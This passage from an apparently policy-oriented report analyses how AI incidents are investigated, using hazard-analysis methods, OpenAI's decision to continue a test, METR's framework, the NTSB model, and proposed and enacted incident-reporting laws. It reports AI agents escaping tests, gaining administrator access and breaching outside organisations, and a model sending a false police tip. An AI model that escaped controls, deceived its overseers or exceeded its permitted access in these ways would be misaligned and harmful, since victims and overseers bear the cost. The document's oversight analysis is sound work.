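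They also identify larger gaps, such as the lack of a widely used system for collecting near misses and of a standard way to classify incidents. They read the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only about half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents, though the companies may do more in private. They also cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company that reviews only its automatic alerts would therefore miss many warnings from staff.

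Sidhu and colleagues limit their monitoring proposals to systems already in use. The attacks on Hugging Face and on the organisations that Claude broke into all happened during tests, so a company should apply the same monitoring rules during training and testing.

### Looking for hazards across the company

A company can also look for structural weaknesses before an incident by using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the forward-looking counterpart of CAST. STPA uses the same map of who controls whom. For every command on the map, analysts ask what would happen if somebody failed to give it, gave it wrongly, gave it at the wrong time, or kept it in force for too long or not long enough.

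Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose staff use AI agents to write code. They based the company on documents published by real developers. They found nobody named in those documents as responsible for reporting incidents or for pausing or restricting a model. The documents gave someone authority to expand a model's use, but nobody authority to reduce it. Real companies may have assigned these powers without publishing the fact.

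Carlucci and colleagues describe two ways an order to stop an agent could come too late. The person in charge may see the need to stop but be held up by a slow approval process, or the warning may never reach that person. OpenAI's account of 7 July fits the second. The leaders in charge had not grasped what responders learned on 27 June, so a faster approval process would not have helped them.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a 2025 study, describes a third possibility in an imagined scenario. Security staff notice that an agent is trying to steal data but delay the shutdown so that urgent research can finish. The study suggests they might do this because they have conflicting goals, mistakenly believe closer monitoring will be enough, have too little authority to overrule research managers, or underestimate the damage. Reviewers can test these ideas, but the scenario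 was published a year before the Hugging Face attack and is not evidence of what happened at OpenAI.

Other researchers are adapting STPA to AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) explains how to apply it to the process of developing an AI system, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (2025) includes governance and organisational structure among the possible sources of failure. *Unsafe at any AUC*, however, leaves open whether the underlying theory will be as useful for AI as for older technologies. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's internal data, so they could not confirm that the weaknesses they describe occur in practice.

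### The decision of 27 June

A structural review of OpenAI's decision to let a test continue on 27 June would have to establish basic facts, such as who made the decision, which the published accounts leave unclear. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff "advised" that the run need not stop, while Axios reported that they "determined" it. If they only gave advice, somebody else may have made the decision.

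| Level | Question | Evidence needed | What different answers would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Could responders see that agents had gained administrator access the day before? | The alert, and the logs available to responders | If not, better logs and alerts. If so, an automatic pause when agents gain such access |
| Staff | Why didn't the activity seem serious enough to stop the run? | Interviews, messages from that day, earlier alerts of the same kind | If most earlier alerts were false, more precise alerts. If hacking seemed normal in a hacking test, a barrier that stops agents from reaching shared services |
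| Local management | Who received the advice, and who could have stopped the run? | On-call instructions, handover notes, the incident record | If nobody had clear authority, give it to a named role. If that person also needed the test results, move the authority outside the research team |
| Company | Did release or training dates affect the decision, and how had executives answered earlier requests for monitoring? | Release calendar, executives' replies, requests for staff and money | If dates mattered, a rule that a serious alert postpones them. If money did, a protected budget for monitoring. If neither did, leave both alone |
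| Regulator | Did any outside rule require the company to monitor the test or report the alert? | Legal advice, the company's published commitments | If so, find out why nobody applied it. If not, report near misses voluntarily |
| Government | Did managers continue because they expected rivals to do the same? | Strategy papers, minutes, interviews with executives | If so, support limits that bind every developer. If not, this decision gives no reason for them |

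The reviewers should establish what the responders knew and saw before examining the company's schedule. If the responders had never heard of a release date and saw nothing unusual, the schedule can't have influenced them directly. It could still have mattered indirectly, if it led the company to run the tests without the monitoring that would have made the danger obvious.

They should also work out what stopping would have achieved. If staff had ended only that run, agents in other tests could have kept using the shared service. If they had stopped all the cybersecurity tests and examined the service thoroughly, they might have found the administrator access eight days earlier. But the agents later escaped through a different, previously unknown weakness, so even a complete stop might only have delayed the attack. A complete stop would have prevented more if OpenAI had then kept the tests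 closed until monitors were running.

### Evidence that the changes work

Evidence from other fields is mixed, and it supports some of these changes more strongly than others. Behm and Powell's workplace investigations give some support for requiring findings at every level, because finding a latent failure was associated with stronger remedies. But that may be because better investigators do both, and England's health care safety board made mostly weak recommendations even though it looked at several levels.

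Publishing a rating scale does not seem to be enough either. Strong remedies were still rare in the Australian investigations of 2022 and 2023, two decades after the hospital scale appeared. A rating might have more effect if managers had to explain why they approved a plan with no strong remedies.

Giving each agreed action an owner and a date probably helps companies finish it, as the unassigned actions from Exercise Alice suggest. But a company that follows up well can still be carrying out a poor plan.

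Analysing incidents together has the most encouraging precedent. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists pooled records of malpractice claims and looked for common causes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) credits the resulting advice with helping to reduce deaths sharply, though better equipment for monitoring patients also spread during those years and contributed to the fall. Many of the paper's contributors work in insurance, and they want insurers to build a similar database for AI. Comparing AI incidents has already shown how often a missing target or an impossible task preceded them, which no single review could have revealed.

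Aviation offers a precedent for candid reporting. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and the American regulator generally doesn't penalise people who promptly report an unintentional violation. Pilots and controllers have submitted a very large number of reports, which suggests that people will describe their mistakes if they feel protected. It doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented.

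AI companies could test some of these changes. A company with dozens of minor incidents a year could assign half of them at random to the new kind of review, then compare the two groups on the strength of the remedies, the hours spent and the number of repeat incidents. Hospitals and air accident investigators would find such a test harder, because they can't replay an accident to see whether the remedy works.

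### What they cost

A thorough analysis takes time, though perhaps less than companies fear. In a Google trial described in the 2025 STPA study, two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing these earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Google was studying the reliability of its services, not dangerous AI, and the estimate relies on hindsight. Five months is still too long to spend on every false alarm. A company could reserve the full review for serious incidents and recurring minor ones, and use a one-page form for the rest.

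The loss of candour is harder to avoid. Several of the changes require people to record things that a company's lawyers would rather not have in writing, such as a warning that executives rejected or a strong remedy they considered too expensive. Staff may respond by making their objections vaguer or raising them only in conversation. Naming an owner for each remedy can also feel like assigning blame, especially if the owner is the engineer who made the mistake.

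A company can reduce these problems by keeping interviews confidential, publishing roles instead of names, and assigning remedies to managers who control the necessary budget. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which could add an incentive. But a company's promises don't bind anyone else, so even if it promises not to punish an engineer for speaking openly to its reviewers, a court could still demand the notes.

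## Whether AI incidents need outside investigators with legal powers

Only a law can keep such notes out of court or make a company hand them to an investigator it did not choose. In 2026, the outside researchers who studied AI companies' incidents from the inside did so by invitation. OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face inquiry, and METR is investigating Anthropic under an agreement that Anthropic signed.

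Voluntary investigation has advantages. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on OpenAI within five weeks of its announcement of the attack, and staff may talk more freely to invited researchers than to an official with a subpoena. But a company can limit what invited researchers examine, or invite no one. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Senator Ed Markey's objection to relying on "companies with little incentive to disclose their failures". As an example, the article reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June. OpenAI learned of this in August but, according to Australia's prime minister, did not tell his government until 10 September, when it emailed a general inbox.

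### METR's framework

METR set out what a full investigation should cover in July 2026, soon after the Hugging Face attack. It wanted companies to log such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions. Some concern the character of the misbehaviour:

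- Which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active?
- How did the agents' reasoning change during the incident?
- Did agents deceive people or collude with one another?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The rest concern its origin in training:

- Did particular rounds of reinforcement learning reward the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
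- Would the company's planned remedies reliably deal with the causes?

To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or copies of the test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data with automated classifiers. METR would ideally add ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. It accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing narrower findings first.

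These questions help establish whether an AI system has learned to cheat, a problem that did not arise at the Texas City refinery and that older accident methods barely cover. But they leave out most of how the company is run, including release dates, staffing, the budget for monitoring, earlier warnings and who may stop a test. An investigator who asked which safeguards were active at OpenAI would learn that its monitors were not running, but would have to go beyond METR's list to ask who had accepted that and why. The investigator could ask this in staff interviews if the terms allowed it.

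METR's narrow focus is reasonable if somebody else investigates the management. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI kept that part for itself.

### How the American transport board works

Advocates of compulsory investigation usually cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress set it up in 1967 with ties to the Department of Transportation, then made it fully independent in 1975. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

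The NTSB does not write or enforce safety rules. The FAA does that for aviation, so the board can blame the FAA without condemning its own work. It did so in January 2026, in its findings on the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter that killed 67 people near Washington a year earlier. The board found that the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach was central to the probable cause. In the Lexington case it had mainly blamed the pilots, so independence makes structural findings possible but doesn't guarantee them.

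The board can inspect wreckage and records and can subpoena documents and witnesses. Rules also require airliners to carry flight recorders, which means much of the evidence exists before anyone asks for it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board relies heavily on the "party system". The investigator in charge invites organisations with useful knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to assign technical staff to the investigation. The FAA is entitled to take part. Lawyers and insurers may not represent a party. The parties help collect the facts and can submit their own conclusions, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. This gives a fairly small agency access to people who know the aircraft, but it also means that a manufacturer's engineers help gather the evidence on whether their employer was at fault.

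Federal law bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence. Courts can still admit investigators' factual reports, and a lawyer can demand the airline's original documents. So the law mainly prevents the board's opinion on the cause from being used to decide who pays.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The transport secretary must respond within 90 days to recommendations made to the department and give reasons for any refusal, a stricter duty than British ministers have when responding to a public inquiry. Congress can legislate if it is dissatisfied with the response. After the Washington collision, House members introduced the ALERT Act, which would require better collision-avoidance technology and changes to air traffic control, according to AVweb's *ALERT Act Aviation Safety Bill Introduced in U.S. House*. The House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act section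 by section* links a section of the bill to the NTSB recommendation it is based on.

Outside the best-run boards, aviation accident reports often go unpublished. International rules call for a public final report on each major accident, if possible within a year. The airline association IATA found that governments had published reports on only 57% of the accidents from 2018 to 2023, and in November 2026 critics were still complaining that many countries don't publish crash reports. An AI investigator would therefore need a duty to publish its findings as well as the power to investigate.

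### What would carry over to AI

| Feature of the NTSB | How it helps investigators reach structural causes | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the regulator | They can blame the regulator's rules or inspections | The United States has no AI equivalent of the FAA to act on the findings |
| Power to compel evidence | They can obtain budgets, staffing plans and executives' messages | They would still need the company's computers and engineers to run its models |
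| Party system | Unions and suppliers can raise causes that the company would leave out | AI researchers mostly have no union, and a rival developer could learn secrets |
| Limits on use in court | The board can name a management failure without deciding a lawsuit | Lawyers could still demand the company's own records |
| No power to enforce | The board can propose costly changes without having to write them as rules | Companies could ignore it, with no regulator to insist |

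The power to compel evidence would help most. If OpenAI's release dates influenced the restart of 7 July, the proof is probably in calendars and messages that no invited researcher has a right to see. The party system would work least well for AI, because even if a board invited independent researchers, victims such as Hugging Face and contractors such as Irregular, only the company would know its model well.

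Another difficulty is that investigations are slow. The NTSB often takes one to two years over a major accident, which is acceptable when the same type of aircraft will fly for decades. By the time a board finished such a report on an AI model, the company might have replaced the model several times. The NTSB partly makes up for the delay by publishing preliminary facts within about a month and issuing urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. Findings about a company's decisions would also stay useful for longer than findings about one model, since the next model would probably come from the same managers working to similar deadlines.

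### Who wants what

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, also supports the aviation model. At a conference in September 2026, he called some accidents unavoidable with new technology and named the FAA and the NTSB as examples to copy, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He wanted the industry to learn as much as possible from each accident. Under the aviation model, however, airlines can't refuse an NTSB investigation or choose which days it covers.

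A week earlier, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate AI breakouts. They argued that the harm had been limited so far, but "luck is no substitute for the law".

Markey's bill, introduced that month, would create such a body. According to Johnson, the five-member Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations could have no more than three members from one party, like the NTSB. It could subpoena witnesses and would examine near misses as well as actual attacks, but it would not assign legal fault. In November a bipartisan group proposed its own cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

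The think tank GovAI focuses on what companies must report. In its September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara argues that the public learned of recent incidents only through companies, victims, researchers and government testers, even though several governments already had reporting laws. The table pairs each of the brief's seven recommendations with a weakness that the incidents of 2025 and 2026 exposed.

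| GovAI's recommendation | Weakness it would address |
|---|---|
| Report near misses | OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents breached Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The most serious break-ins happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed the terms of their own inquiries |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator | Outsiders could not always tell whose agent they had found |
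| Specify which data companies must keep | Staff recognised some incidents weeks or months late |
| Try out "safe harbours" for early, candid reports | A frank report can help someone sue the company |
| Require plans for fixes, check them and share the lessons | Companies mostly monitor their own promises |

The second recommendation fills a gap in earlier thinking. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued for a compulsory system by comparing frontier AI with nuclear power and aviation, but the proposed system covered only models already in use, so it would have missed most of the following year's break-ins.

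Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026 with two Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. Its sponsors drew it from a broader AI bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Obernolte wants one set of national rules instead of a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, one of the Democratic co-sponsors, gave another reason on X after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins: "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" (CFO Dive).

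The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo annual independent audits, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. Licensed outside organisations would also continually assess the largest developers, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. These powers mostly concern a company's precautions before an accident. An audit might prevent an accident by finding that a monitoring policy was too weak, but it is not designed to establish who ignored a warning on a particular day.

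Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The Republicans' participation is notable because the White House opposes regulating AI.

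### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold. The law's wording suggests this was because nobody was hurt. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the law reserves that term for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

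If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count as an incident even if no one is injured. But the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk, which would be hard to establish for agents trying to score well on a test.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. Serious incidents include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Many large developers have also signed a code of practice, under which they are also expected to report serious cybersecurity breaches and analyse root causes. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine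 sharing of the lessons with other developers.

The American government responded in October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had filed visa applications on a real State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm, although Congress had passed no law to back this demand. The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

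The next day, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices. The agencies use "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term, for advanced AI in general. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no outsider is affected. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

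*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. The guidance therefore covers authority inside the company, which mattered in OpenAI's restart of 7 July and which reporting laws mostly don't address.

| Rule | Binding? | The Hugging Face attack | Outside investigation |
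|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Below the threshold, according to officials | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Yes | OpenAI notified the authorities | Not required |
| White House demand | No law behind it | Came three months later | Process still in design in October |
| October guidance | No | Fits the definition of a control incident | Encourages work with independent auditors |

The broadest American definition is thus in voluntary guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists further work on evidence collection and on who is responsible for what, so the guidance may become more specific, but NIST can't make it compulsory.

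### Would compulsion make companies hide more?

Anthropic found its break-ins by searching its own records. If every discovery led to a subpoena, other companies might search less carefully. Candid reports would also be risky because, as Hoefer points out, prosecutors as well as plaintiffs could use them.

GovAI's safe harbours and Markey's ban on assigning fault are two possible responses, but neither would fully protect a company, because the original emails would still exist. A legislature could also make silence riskier by penalising late reports more heavily than the incidents themselves. Several studies favour a mixture of reporting systems. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued for combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine systems in other industries and considers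 how thresholds for compulsory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels.

Reporting deadlines that run from discovery also help little when a company is slow to notice an incident. Claude sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. A deadline of 15 days from discovery would hardly have shortened the delay. Most of it came before Anthropic noticed the tip, so a duty to monitor tests would have helped more.

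### Secrets and political control

AI companies worry that an investigation could expose their training methods and model weights. A rival or a foreign government could gain a great deal from an investigator's files, and a public agency holding copies of several companies' models would be an attractive target for theft. Investigators could reduce this risk by working on the company's premises, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. Capitol Releases describes a federal reporting bill that would protect sensitive and classified information and let companies send a first report and fill in the details later. It is crucial who decides what stays secret, because a company has an interest in treating an embarrassing memo as a trade secret, whereas an outside board could publish the memo and withhold the training method.

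Political control is harder to guard against. President Biden's 2021 order on cybersecurity called for a review board modelled on the NTSB, as PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported. Officials and private experts served part-time on the resulting Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies.

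A board created by Congress would be only somewhat safer from political pressure than one created by presidential order. The president removed the NTSB's vice-chair in May 2025, and the Chemical Safety Board depends on Congress to save its budget. A government that sees AI as a race with China might also not want to hear that an American company should slow down. Voluntary investigators avoid this pressure but depend on the companies' goodwill. Having both kinds of investigator would make it harder for either to suppress a finding.

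### Are there enough investigators?

According to Johnson, researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped from tests over the summer. Few people outside those companies know how to investigate such cases. Critics already complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood, instead of established security firms. This criticism is only partly fair to OpenAI, which also hired CrowdStrike.

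Whether investigators would be in short supply depends mostly on how serious an incident must be to get a full investigation. Suppose that a full investigation takes three people eight weeks and that each investigator works 48 weeks a year. A board would then need 250 investigators to cover 500 incidents a year, but only five to cover the ten worst. It could collect short reports on the rest and look for patterns, much as the NTSB gives most small aircraft accidents far less attention than an airliner crash.

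Investigators may also be easier to find for structural questions than for technical ones. Only a few hundred people may be able to work out how training led a model to attack a website, but many accident investigators and auditors know how to find out why a manager overruled a warning.

### Would a new board stop at technical causes?

Markey's board could still miss the structural causes. It would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, so the attack on it might not qualify, and a false police tip is not a hack. The bill includes gaps in federal regulation among the things to examine, so investigators would look beyond the company. But in his account of the bill, Johnson mentions no duty to examine release schedules, budgets or the decision to run a test. The technical staff he lists are engineers, malware analysts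 and digital forensic experts, who will find software flaws if investigators find what they look for.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's work suggests that outside investigators can examine a company's priorities without subpoenas, as the presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon also did. In 2024, after investigating Chinese hackers' theft of American officials' email from Microsoft, the board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate. It recommended that Microsoft's leaders consider delaying new features until security had improved. However, Microsoft chose to cooperate, and a company with more to hide might have refused.

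These cases suggest that the questions a board is required to answer matter at least as much as its legal powers. The independent Swedish board that investigated the hospital death had broad freedom but still focused mainly on the patient's immediate care. Congress could require a board to make findings on schedules, staffing, earlier warnings and whether the company should have run the test at all, or explain why it made none. It could also require the board to employ people who study organisations, as the Columbia investigators did with Diane Vaughan.
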